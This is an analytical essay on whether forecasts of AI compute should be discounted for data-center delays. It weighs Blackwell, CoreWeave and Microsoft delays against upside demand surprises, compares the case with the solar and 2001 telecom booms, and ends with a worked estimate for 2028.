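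The shortfall was at least 22,700 racks, which would have held 1.6 million processors. Yet Nvidia's data-center revenue for nearly the same period was 1.35 times the consensus forecast of May 2024, partly because many Blackwell chips went into ordinary servers, for which analysts had not cut their sales forecasts. The first forecast of 80,000 racks was probably also too high. Filling them would have taken 5.8 million processors, more than twice the number of Blackwell chips that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia had shipped by October 2025.

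Morgan Stanley expected 70,000 to 80,000 racks to ship in 2026. If that forecast is right, shipments reached the top of the original range about a year late.

Nvidia described the ramp more favorably. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in May, Kress said major hyperscalers were each deploying nearly 1,000 racks a week on average. Four companies at that rate would install about 4,000 a week. After six more months of growth, Morgan Stanley's estimate for all of November was 5,500 racks, or about 1,300 a week. Kress's figure would fit better if it covered all the hyperscalers together. A forecaster who took it literally would have greatly overestimated how many racks were running.

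The delay seems to have been worst for the first version. Nvidia gave the GB300 the same size, electrical requirements and mechanical design as the GB200 so manufacturers and data centers could reuse what they had built. By the quarter to April 2025, Blackwell provided nearly 70% of the division's revenue from processors and servers, and the switch from Hopper was almost complete.

### Late buildings and lower spending

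Chips that arrive on time still need a finished data center. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, leases many of its buildings from developers as powered shells, which are finished buildings with electricity but no servers. Chief executive Michael Intrator said on CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), in November, that one developer was behind schedule. CoreWeave cut its 2025 capital spending guidance from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, as Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave stock slides after guidance cut* reported, and lowered its revenue guidance slightly.

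| 2025, in billions of dollars | Earlier guidance | November guidance | Outcome | Ratio to earlier midpoint | Ratio to November midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 20–23 | 12–14 | 14.9 | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| Revenue | 5.15–5.35 | 5.05–5.15 | About 5.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

CoreWeave's capex guidance fell by 40% at the midpoint, while its revenue guidance fell by only 3%. One reason is that chips installed near the end of a year earn little revenue that year. Another is that CoreWeave doesn't count equipment as capex until it is in service. In the third quarter it reported capex of $1.9 billion, but the value of its unfinished projects rose by $2.8 billion, so it had acquired about $4.7 billion of buildings and equipment, 2.5 times the reported capex. Nvidia had probably already booked the sale of many of the chips included in the $4.7 billion.

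CoreWeave's management described the cut as a change in timing and expected much of the spending to move into the first quarter of 2026, according to *Story Stocks* (2025). The affected customer agreed to later delivery without reducing its contract. Later results support management's account. CoreWeave finished the late deployments sooner than it had predicted in November and spent $8.2 billion in the fourth quarter, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). By the February 2026 call, it had delivered more than 50,000 processors to that customer. It also ended 2025 with more than 850 megawatts running, matching the November forecast in Constellation Research's *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race*.

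CoreWeave's 2025 capex was 31% below one forecast and 15% above another made a few months later. A list of upside surprises based only on the latest guidance would include CoreWeave's 2025 result, although the company's largest reported delay occurred that year. Even the larger gap, $6.6 billion below the earlier forecast's midpoint, was less than 2% of what the hyperscalers spent that year, so the effect on industry totals was small.

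Microsoft had a similar problem at about the same time. On a podcast in the autumn of 2025, chief executive Satya Nadella said that the company was short of powered buildings rather than chips, and that it could end up with chips in storage that it could not plug in. He did not say how many chips were waiting or when their buildings had been due, so we can't work out the length of the delay from his remark. Microsoft's capex still exceeded its forecast in the third quarter of 2025. Companies usually count equipment as capex when they buy it, so a chip in storage adds as much to the total as one in use.

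In October 2026 Microsoft cut its expected capex for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late with computing capacity. Some of their contracts slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. If the contracts include finance leases, the late start moves that capex into 2027. The outlet suggests that the suppliers may be smaller cloud companies that run Nvidia chips, but does not name them.

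One such company, IREN, soon moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Its AI cloud business brought in $200 million in the latest quarter, or $800 million annualized, so it needs to grow about fivefold to reach the target. Microsoft was meanwhile reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies.

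The $5 billion cut was 3% of Microsoft's plan and less than 1% of the four hyperscalers' combined guidance. In the same week, Fitzgerald reported record quarterly spending by the four companies.

Someone watching only capex could easily mistake such a cut for weaker demand. Orders and sales help show whether demand has weakened. CoreWeave's contracted backlog almost doubled, to $55.6 billion, in the quarter when its building was late. Microsoft's Azure revenue grew 48% in the quarter before its cut, up from 43% (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft*) in the previous quarter. If customers had been losing interest, growth in both should have slowed.

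Companies discuss delays on earnings calls when the delays change a number that investors follow. They have little reason to mention a data center that opened on time, or a late one too small to affect those numbers. The CoreWeave and Microsoft cases therefore show that delays continued during the boom, but not how late the average data center was.

### The H20 limits were a different kind of shock

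Nvidia lost billions of dollars of sales in 2025 because the US government restricted exports of the H20, its slower chip for China, on April 9. The restriction allowed no time to sell existing stock. Nvidia had booked $4.6 billion of H20 revenue that quarter before the restriction, but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments, which would have been larger if it had not been able to reuse some of the materials.

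The limits explain why Nvidia's smallest beat between 2023 and 2025 came in that quarter. Revenue was 2% above the guidance Nvidia had issued about six weeks before the restrictions. With the missing $2.5 billion, it would have been 8% above, the same as two quarters earlier. Nvidia's guidance for the July quarter already excluded about $8 billion of lost H20 sales, and revenue beat it by 4%. By the October quarter, Nvidia's data-center chip sales to China were close to zero, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025), but total revenue still exceeded guidance by 6%.

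Because the H20 was so slow, the limits reduced computing power by less than they reduced revenue.

A forecaster can account for export limits by estimating the chance of new restrictions and the sales they would affect, then applying that estimate separately from any schedule discount. A schedule discount is the wrong correction here because it assumes that chips will arrive later, whereas export limits can stop sales altogether. Even perfect project planning doesn't reduce that risk. Counting the H20 as a late project would exaggerate the planning fallacy, and counting it as weak demand would also be wrong, because Nvidia already had orders for the chips.

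### Colossus, built in about four months

Some projects finished early. In May 2024, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Elon Musk had told investors in the AI company xAI that he wanted a very large supercomputer running by the autumn of 2025. In September 2024, Musk announced that xAI had brought the cluster, Colossus, online in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, after 122 days of work. By November, according to MarketBeat's transcript, Nvidia was citing the cluster's performance to advertise its networking equipment, which suggests that much of the cluster was in use.

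That is about a year ahead of the reported target. xAI also said that others told it the project would take 24 months, but it said this publicly after finishing, so the earlier report is better evidence of a forecast.

xAI saved time by avoiding the slowest steps. It moved into a disused appliance factory instead of constructing a building. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in portable gas turbines, and it rented mobile cooling equipment. It ran turbines before it had an air permit for them, on the argument that temporary units did not need one. Environmental groups objected, and the county did not approve a permit, for 15 turbines, until July 2025. The chips themselves were H100s, which Nvidia had been selling for about two years, so xAI avoided the troubles of a new design.

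Colossus is good evidence that a company can shorten the wait for a site if it will pay more and accept legal risk. It is weaker evidence about data centers in general, because empty factories near large power lines and rental turbines are both in limited supply. Building quickly mainly reduced how long xAI's chips sat idle and did not add to the total supply of chips. The cluster's 100,000 H100s were about 3% of the computing power Nvidia sold in fiscal 2025, and another buyer would presumably have taken them if xAI had been slower.

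### How strong demand lengthens the wait

Rising demand can push total output above forecasts while making individual projects late. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has 100 on order, so a new customer waits about a year. Orders then jump to 200 a year, and the factory raises its output by 20% a year. After one year it has made 120 and has 180 on order, an 18-month wait at its current rate. After two years it is making 144 a year, 44% more than at the start, but it has 236 on order, so a new customer waits about 20 months instead of 12.

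The wait for transformers, which convert grid electricity to the voltage a site needs, changed much more. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie estimated that the average wait rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, and that some large units took up to 210 weeks. AI was only one cause. Grid operators were also replacing old equipment and connecting wind and solar farms, and manufacturers were still recovering from the pandemic. AI data centers faced the same waits as other buyers.

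Some data-center owners tried to avoid the grid by generating their own electricity, which led to a queue for gas turbines. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova, a major manufacturer, had sold nearly all of its output through 2028, so a new buyer faced a wait of about three years. The memory maker SK Hynix had also essentially sold out its 2026 capacity by October 2025, so a customer without a contract could wait more than a year before production even began.

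The supply of skilled labor is harder to expand than factory capacity. An electrician's apprenticeship in the United States usually lasts four or five years, so the number of qualified workers can't double during a two-year boom. Contractors can only hire crews away from one another, which speeds up one site by slowing another. CoreWeave's Intrator said developers across the industry faced "unprecedented pressure across supply chains". He did not say whether that pressure or an ordinary mishap had delayed CoreWeave's own building.

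Demand also encouraged Nvidia to adopt a new kind of packaging, a two-part processor, liquid cooling and 72-processor racks in a single generation, and a problem with any of them could delay the finished system. Buildings had to change just as quickly. According to Bajarin, a July 2024 forecast put the average rack at 40 kilowatts by 2030, but Nvidia's newest systems already draw 120 to 142 kilowatts. These are the highest-power racks, not average ones, but a developer who had designed a site around the forecast would have had to rework its power and cooling before installing them.

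A long wait for equipment delays a project when the wait grows after the company has set its schedule. A company that knows a transformer will take 120 weeks can order it 120 weeks ahead and open on time. In the transformer factory example, a customer who planned on a one-year wait but ordered a year later would finish six months late, even if everyone on the project worked as fast as planned. If waits stop growing, later projects can build the full wait into their schedules, and this source of delay should shrink even while equipment remains scarce. Huang's remark that customers now secure land, power and buildings two or three years before the chips suggests that some of them have started doing this.

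## Whether upside surprises cancel a discount for delay

Underestimating demand makes a compute forecast too low, and overlooking delays makes it too high. A forecaster can drop the discount for delay only if these two errors are about the same size. The demand error is a ratio and the delay error is a number of months, but compute has grown steadily enough since 2024 to convert between them.

### Converting a surplus into months

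If compute doubles every *D* months and the outcome is *R* times the forecast, then:

Months gained = *D* × log₂(*R*)

The base-2 logarithm of a ratio is the number of doublings it represents: one for a ratio of 2, two for a ratio of 4, and about a third for a ratio of 1.25. If compute doubles every *D* months, a delay of *m* months divides the compute available on a given date by 2 to the power of *m*/*D*.

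The table uses the nine-month doubling time that Epoch AI has measured since 2024 and, for comparison, the seven months in its earlier estimate.

| Surprise | Ratio | Months gained if compute doubles in nine months | Months gained if it doubles in seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI chips at the end of 2025, against Dean's forecast | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Hyperscaler capex growth of 50% against 20% expected | 1.25 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
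| Nvidia's fiscal 2026 data-center revenue, against the May 2024 consensus | 1.35 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| CoWoS capacity in 2025, cautious estimate | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| CoWoS capacity in 2025, later forecast against earlier one | 2.7–3.2 | 13–15 | 10–12 |

The capex surprise offsets a delay of about three months. A 12-month delay reduces compute by a factor of about 2.5 if compute doubles every nine months, so to offset this, companies would have to install two and a half times as much as the forecaster expected.

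Only the upside surprises in packaging come close to cancelling the discount for delay, and the highest packaging ratios compare one forecast with another. The cautious estimate for packaging offsets nine months of delay. When compute grows faster, a surprise of the same size offsets less delay, and a delay of a given length reduces compute by more. If compute doubles every seven months, a 12-month delay reduces it by a factor of 3.3.

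The conversion depends above all on using spending and packaging as proxies for compute. Spending 25% more on capex buys 25% more compute only if the extra money goes to the same mix of goods at the same prices. It probably bought more than that in 2024 and 2025, because budgets were shifting towards chips. In 2026 it may buy less, because memory is more expensive and construction is slower. Lee and Greenbaum of Goldman Sachs argue in *Tracking Trillions* (2026) that if buyers respond to cheaper custom chips by using more of them, total spending stays about the same while compute rises. A forecaster who watches only spending would miss that change. CoWoS wafers are an equally imprecise measure of compute, because newer packages take up more of each wafer but also hold faster processors.

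A year's capex also pays only for that year's additions to the stock. When the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, those additions make up 60% of the year-end total. Adding 25% more than expected therefore raises the total by 15%, which is a lead of 1.8 months, compared with 2.9 months if the whole stock were 25% larger.

To compare an upside surprise with a delay, a forecaster also has to convert the surprise into months using the growth rate that actually occurred. At the 20% growth that analysts expected, capex would have reached its actual level about 15 months later than it did. Those 15 months measure the analysts' error, but they can't be set against a delay, because the effect of a late data center depends on actual growth, not expected growth.

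### The case for dropping the discount

The stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 already reflected the delays, and it was still about 10% above Dean's forecast. Dean forecast 18 million H100-equivalents, and companies had bought about 20 million. A forecaster who subtracted another six months of growth from Dean's figure, at the rate Dean assumed, would have predicted 12 million.

The same is true of most forecasts made between 2022 and 2024. The tournament's forecasts of training costs were too low by a factor of three to five, and Morningstar's forecast of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 sales was too low by a factor of 3.8. A six-month discount would have raised the error of a compute forecast built on the May 2024 consensus from a factor of 1.35 to a factor of 2.1.

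One of the few clear overestimates now looks more accurate. An audit in June 2025 found no cluster larger than 150,000 H100-equivalents, half of the 300,000 that Aschenbrenner's growth rate implied. Epoch AI's newer site-by-site data put the largest data center, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, at 300,000 in that same month. A data center can hold more than one cluster, so this doesn't fully vindicate the forecast. But part of the apparent shortfall seems to have arisen because outsiders couldn't verify all the capacity at the time.

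There is also an economic argument that delays matter less than they seem to. In Lee and Greenbaum's base case, shortages of power, labor and equipment slow construction without reducing what companies eventually build. Some companies even pay twice, for instance by installing their own generators while they wait for a grid connection. In May 2026 Lee and Greenbaum judged that conditions were closer to this base case than to their stress case, though "the buffer is not wide". However, a year's delay hardly affects their estimate, which covers total investment through 2031, but greatly affects a forecast of the compute running on a particular date.

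The larger weakness of the case is that most of these low forecasts were not plans. Kahneman and Tversky's warning applies to people estimating their own projects, and several forecasts closer to that description were too high. In 2025, shipments of Blackwell racks, CoreWeave's capex and TSMC's AI accelerator revenue all fell at least 20% short of early forecasts, and a discount would have improved all three forecasts. Meta's budgets for 2024 and 2025 were too low, but a budget is a decision about how much to buy and has no finish date.

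### The case for keeping it

A surplus of one input can't make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a forecaster expects chips and powered buildings for 20 million H100-equivalents. Companies buy chips for 25 million, 1.25 times the forecast, but the buildings are six months late, so only 63% of the expected space is available on the forecast date. Only about 13 million can run, because that is all the buildings can hold. Multiplying the two errors together (1.25 × 0.63 = 0.79) would wrongly give about 16 million. The spare chips shorten the recovery, because companies can fill the buildings quickly once they open, but they don't increase the number running on the forecast date.

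Nadella described this situation when he said Microsoft might have chips it could not plug in. Nobody has published enough data to show how common it was.

The right discount also depends on whether a forecaster counts chips sold or chips running. Dean's forecast of 18 million was below the number sold but above the number running, which was probably 12 million to 16 million. A three-month discount for delay would have lowered the forecast to 14.7 million, further from the number sold but close to the middle of the range for chips running.

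The record is also short. Analysts' consensus at the start of the year was too low for 2024, for 2025 and almost certainly for 2026. If a consensus were equally likely to be too high or too low each year, three low years in a row would happen one time in eight. The errors were large, so luck is a poor explanation, but one misjudgment about the same few buyers could have caused all three.

A discount of a fixed number of months may be too small if growth slows. At a nine-month doubling time, a tenfold increase in compute takes about 30 months and a hundredfold increase takes about 60. If the doubling time lengthens to 12 months, they take about 40 and 80. Slower growth therefore delays the tenfold increase by 10 months and the hundredfold increase by 20, even if no project slips.

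In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared a simple extension of OpenAI's past compute growth with the company's own spending projection to 2030, which grows at a similar rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. If AI progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as their model assumes, the date when AI completes month-long software tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable, since it rules out AI speeding up its own development without more compute. But the projected slowdown in compute growth doesn't depend on that assumption, and an upside surprise worth three months would offset little of a delay measured in years.

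### Counting the same delay twice

Much of the disagreement disappears once forecasters separate projections based on owners' plans from projections based on running compute. If every data center opens six months late, the compute running at any time is what owners had planned to have running six months earlier. That is less than planned, but it grows at the same rate. A forecaster who extends the record of running compute will be right without a discount, because the record already includes the late openings. Taking off another six months would make the forecast 37% too low if compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

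A second forecaster adds up announced projects as if they will all open on time. That total is six months too early, so it needs the discount for delay. It also omits projects that companies have not announced yet, so it needs an upward correction too, which should be larger for dates further ahead.

OpenAI, for example, forecasts internally that its data-center capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a six-month delay would leave OpenAI with 7.6 gigawatts at the end of 2027. The plan could also grow before then, as Meta's budgets did. The 12-gigawatt figure doesn't account for either a delay or an expansion.

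An extrapolation needs a correction for delay only if the delay changes. If the delay lengthens once, from six months to nine, the forecaster should subtract three months of growth. If it lengthens by three months every year, operating compute advances only nine months along the planned path each calendar year, and annual growth falls from 2.5-fold to about twofold. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI, whom Whitfill and colleagues cite, argued in 2025 that increasing lead times would slow compute growth this way. The recent trend may already include some of that slowing, in which case only further lengthening calls for a discount.

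Epoch AI's growth rate describes chips sold, so it already includes every delay up to the sale, such as Blackwell's redesign, but no delay between the sale and the moment a chip starts working. A forecast of running compute based on this rate should subtract the usual installation time once, plus any increase in that time. This doesn't count any delay twice, because it only adjusts for the difference between chips sold and chips running.

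An extrapolation also includes past upside surprises. The 2.5-fold growth since 2024 includes all the spending that analysts did not foresee, so adding a further allowance for surprises means predicting that growth will speed up.

### Solar forecasts that stayed too low for decades

A forecaster who relies on upside surprises to offset future delays assumes that the surprises will continue. They can continue for a very long time, as they did when solar power kept exceeding forecasts.

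The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, predicted that solar capacity would grow by 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) puts the actual average at 38%. Over ten years, annual growth of 19% multiplies capacity by 5.7, while 38% multiplies it by 25, or 4.4 times as much. Greenpeace, which had every reason to be hopeful about solar, also forecast too little growth between 2007 and 2010 because it expected the early growth rates to fall.

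Creutzig attributes the errors partly to the models, which represented government policy as something like a single carbon price and understated how quickly costs fall with experience. The cost of solar modules dropped about 23% each time total capacity doubled, so faster building lowered prices, which led to more building.

The IEA explained its caution in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* Annual solar installations had grown 27% a year over the five years to 2017, reaching 97 gigawatts. At that rate they would pass 200 gigawatts in 2020 and 2,100 in 2030, but the policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 gigawatts a year. The agency also noted that annual additions of onshore wind had dropped from 65 gigawatts in 2015 to 44 in 2017, even though costs had kept falling.

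Extending the 27% trend from 97 gigawatts gives 656 gigawatts for 2025. The world added 664 gigawatts of solar capacity that year, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). Coming within about 1% after eight years was partly luck, but the crude extrapolation was far closer than the policy goals. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer wrote in pv magazine that even the IEA's most ambitious 2022 scenario had annual installations peaking at 657 gigawatts in 2040.

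The IEA kept raising its forecasts for renewable power, but growth still exceeded them. Gabbatiss (2022) calculated in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* that by December 2022 the agency expected 76% more growth than it had two years before. Renewable additions in 2023, three-quarters of them solar, still came to 507 gigawatts, 1.15 times the agency's earlier estimate of 440 (Argus Media, *Renewable additions up 50pc to new record in 2023*, 2024). For 2024, the energy think tank Ember estimated 593 gigawatts of solar additions, almost 200 more than the IEA's main forecast from that January, or about 1.5 times the forecast (The Eco Experts, *Surge in global solar capacity exceeds industry expectations*).

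In October 2025 the IEA instead cut its forecast of renewable growth to 2030 by 5%, mainly because it expected less solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The industry association SolarPower Europe expects the world to install 612 gigawatts of solar in 2026, 8% less than in 2025, which would be the first fall in more than 20 years. The 27% trend would have required 834 gigawatts.

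The decline comes from China, which had been installing about half of the world's new solar. A change in its policies is expected to reduce its installations by 24% in 2026, while every other region continues to grow. In April 2026 China added 10 gigawatts, 79% less than a year earlier (Patel, 2026, *Why China's solar boom is slowing down*). Forecasters had missed the boom for two decades, but at least some of them anticipated a slowdown.

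As with solar, better AI hardware keeps lowering the price of what customers want, and forecasters kept expecting growth to return to normal. AI hardware also depends on a few buyers, so if two or three hyperscalers changed their plans, it could affect chip sales the way Chinese policy affected solar.

### The fiber boom that ended in 2001

Telecommunications companies in the late 1990s had a run of good news much like Nvidia's, and it ended within weeks. Spending on telecom equipment grew 17% a year from 1995 to 2000 and fell 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). If a forecaster had extended the trend by one year, actual spending in 2001 would have been 65% of the forecast (0.76 ÷ 1.17).

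Nortel, a Canadian maker of optical equipment, was one of the largest suppliers. In November 2000 its chief executive, John Roth, expected the market to grow more than 20% in 2001 and Nortel to grow significantly faster (CNN Money's *Nortel fine tunes estimates* (2000)). On January 18, 2001, Nortel reported quarterly revenue of $8.8 billion, above the consensus of $8.67 billion, and forecast 30% growth for the year, about what analysts expected (CNN Money's *Nortel meets 4Q target* (2001)). A month later it cut its growth forecast to 15% and its first-quarter revenue forecast from $8.1 billion to $6.3 billion (Los Angeles Times' *Revenue Forecasts Mixed at Optics Firms*).

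Even a forecast of 15% growth was far too high. Nortel's revenue fell 37%, from $27.95 billion in 2000 to $17.51 billion in 2001, according to The Register (2002). The ratio of actual revenue to the revenue implied by January's forecast of 30% growth was 0.48.

Full order books did not protect suppliers from a slowdown. Corning, which made the fiber itself, sold out of its fiber products in 2000, but by February 2001 it had cut a forecast of 2001 revenue growth from between 75% and 90% to 50% (CNN Money, 2001). SK Hynix's sold-out memory and TSMC's packaging shortage similarly show that customers for AI hardware wanted more than suppliers could make when they placed their orders, but they are weak evidence of what customers will want a year later.

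The companies had misjudged demand. Odlyzko found in *What caused the telecom crash* that US long-distance fiber capacity grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew about fourfold. Companies laid five times as many miles of fiber, and new equipment let each fiber carry 100 times as much.

Many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. It was doubling about once a year. They also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network, although the internet used only 10% of the bandwidth in 1997. Private data lines used 45% and grew 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and grew 10%. Four years of growth at those rates gives

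0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

which matches the fourfold growth that Odlyzko reports. Doubling every three months would have multiplied traffic more than 65,000-fold over the same four years.

By mid-2001, 95% of the fiber was idle, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. The price of a ten-year contract for one common type of line had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. This is the clearest difference from AI in 2026, when the rental price of AI processors rose and cloud companies reported more demand than they could serve. Rental prices and the share of chips in use are probably better early signs of a similar bust than orders.

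The AI buildout resembles the telecom boom in scale and financing. Goldman Sachs calculated in December 2025 that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match that boom's peak as a share of the economy. By October 2026, the four companies' guidance totaled about $730 billion. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that cash capex at the same four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter (*AI data centers*). Money was already getting scarcer in telecoms when Nortel forecast 30% growth, and its chief financial officer mentioned a "tightening of capital within the telecom sector" in the same statement.

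### If demand disappoints

During a boom, unexpectedly high spending and delays offset each other. With 2.5-fold annual growth, spending 1.25 times the forecast and a three-month delay give 1.25 × 0.80 = 1.00, so a forecast with no adjustment for either would have been right.

If demand disappoints as it did in telecoms, companies might install 0.65 times as much as the forecaster expected, with projects still slipping by three months. The slip matters less than before because growth is slower. At 1.5-fold growth a year, it leaves 90% of the expected amount instead of 80%, so the combined result is 0.65 × 0.90 = 0.59 times the forecast. Both errors now make the forecast too high, and a forecaster who had dropped the discount because upside surprises were offsetting the delays would have no correction for delay when it was needed.

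Lower demand shortens some delays. With fewer orders, transformers and turbines arrive sooner, and electricians are easier to hire. But delays can also reduce demand. In Lee and Greenbaum's stress case, so many projects stall at once that investors begin to doubt whether AI revenue will arrive soon enough to justify the cost, so companies postpone or shrink their plans. Developers who depend on borrowing would be affected first, because they have to keep paying interest on buildings that earn nothing.

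Upside surprises offset delays during booms, so a forecaster who counts on them to do so is also predicting that the boom will continue.

### A forecast with separate adjustments

A forecaster in December 2026 might want to know how much AI compute will be running at the end of 2028. If recent growth holds, companies will have bought about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, including 32 million during that year.

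The forecaster starts from budgets. The five largest hyperscalers are spending nearly $800 billion in 2026, and Morgan Stanley expects about $1.2 trillion from five large companies in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028. Spending would therefore rise about 50% and then 17%. If the rest of the market grows at the same rate and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, companies will add:

- 2027: 32 × 1.5 × 1.3 ≈ 62 million
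- 2028: 62 × 1.17 × 1.3 ≈ 95 million

The total bought by the end of 2028 is then about 209 million. (Extending 2.5-fold growth for two years would give 325 million, so these budgets already imply a marked slowdown.)

The quantity adjustment multiplies the additions in 2027 and 2028, since nearly all of the first 52 million already exist. For the high case, the forecaster uses 1.35, the ratio of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue to a consensus forecast made about 20 months earlier. In the low case, spending falls 24% in 2027, as telecom-equipment spending did in 2001, instead of rising 50%, which gives a multiplier of 0.76 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.5.

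The date adjustment sets the lag between a chip's sale and when it starts running. The forecaster uses lags of about one quarter (Epoch AI's median), two quarters (Epoch's upper figure), and three quarters (in case buildings and power fall further behind). With a two-quarter lag, the chips running at the end of December 2028 are those sold by the end of June 2028. The table shows the results in millions of H100-equivalents, assuming smooth growth within each year.

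| Additions compared with budgets | One-quarter lag | Two-quarter lag | Three-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 117 | 104 | 93 |
| As budgeted | 180 | 155 | 133 |
| 1.35 times | 224 | 190 | 161 |

A forecaster who instead applies one flat discount might take six months off the 209 million at the recent 2.5-fold growth rate, which gives 132 million. Varying the discount from three to nine months gives a range of 105 million to 166 million, compared with 93 million to 224 million from the separate adjustments. The flat range leaves out most outcomes in which spending beats the budgets again, and its low end is slightly too high to cover the worst outcomes.

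The flat discount is also too large for the delay it represents. On these budgets, the total grows only about 1.8-fold in 2028, so a six-month lag reduces it to 155 million, not 132 million. The forecaster based the discount on a growth rate from one method but applied it to a projection made with another.

Over two years, the number of chips supplied matters more than when they start running. With a two-quarter lag, moving from the low case to the high case multiplies the result by 1.8, while shortening the lag from three quarters to one in the budgeted case multiplies it by 1.35. For the end of 2027, timing matters more, because most of the chips that could be running by then have already been sold or ordered. The same two changes multiply that result by 1.3 and 1.5 respectively. A forecast for next year should therefore focus on buildings and power, and a longer one on budgets and demand.

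A forecaster can combine the table's cases into a single estimate by weighting each by its probability. Suppose the low case has a 20% chance, the budgeted case 50% and the high case 30%, all with a two-quarter lag. The average is then 155 million, the same as in the budgeted case, so the chance of another upside surprise only offsets the chance of a bust, and the full discount for delay remains. If a bust were much less likely, with a 5% chance for the low case and 45% for the high case, the average would be about 168 million, still well below the 209 million bought.

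Neither adjustment covers uncertainty about prices. If computing power per dollar improved by only 10% a year, because memory stayed expensive or Nvidia raised its prices, the same budgets would buy a total of about 173 million by the end of 2028 instead of 209 million. One extra quarter of delay would reduce the total by about as much.
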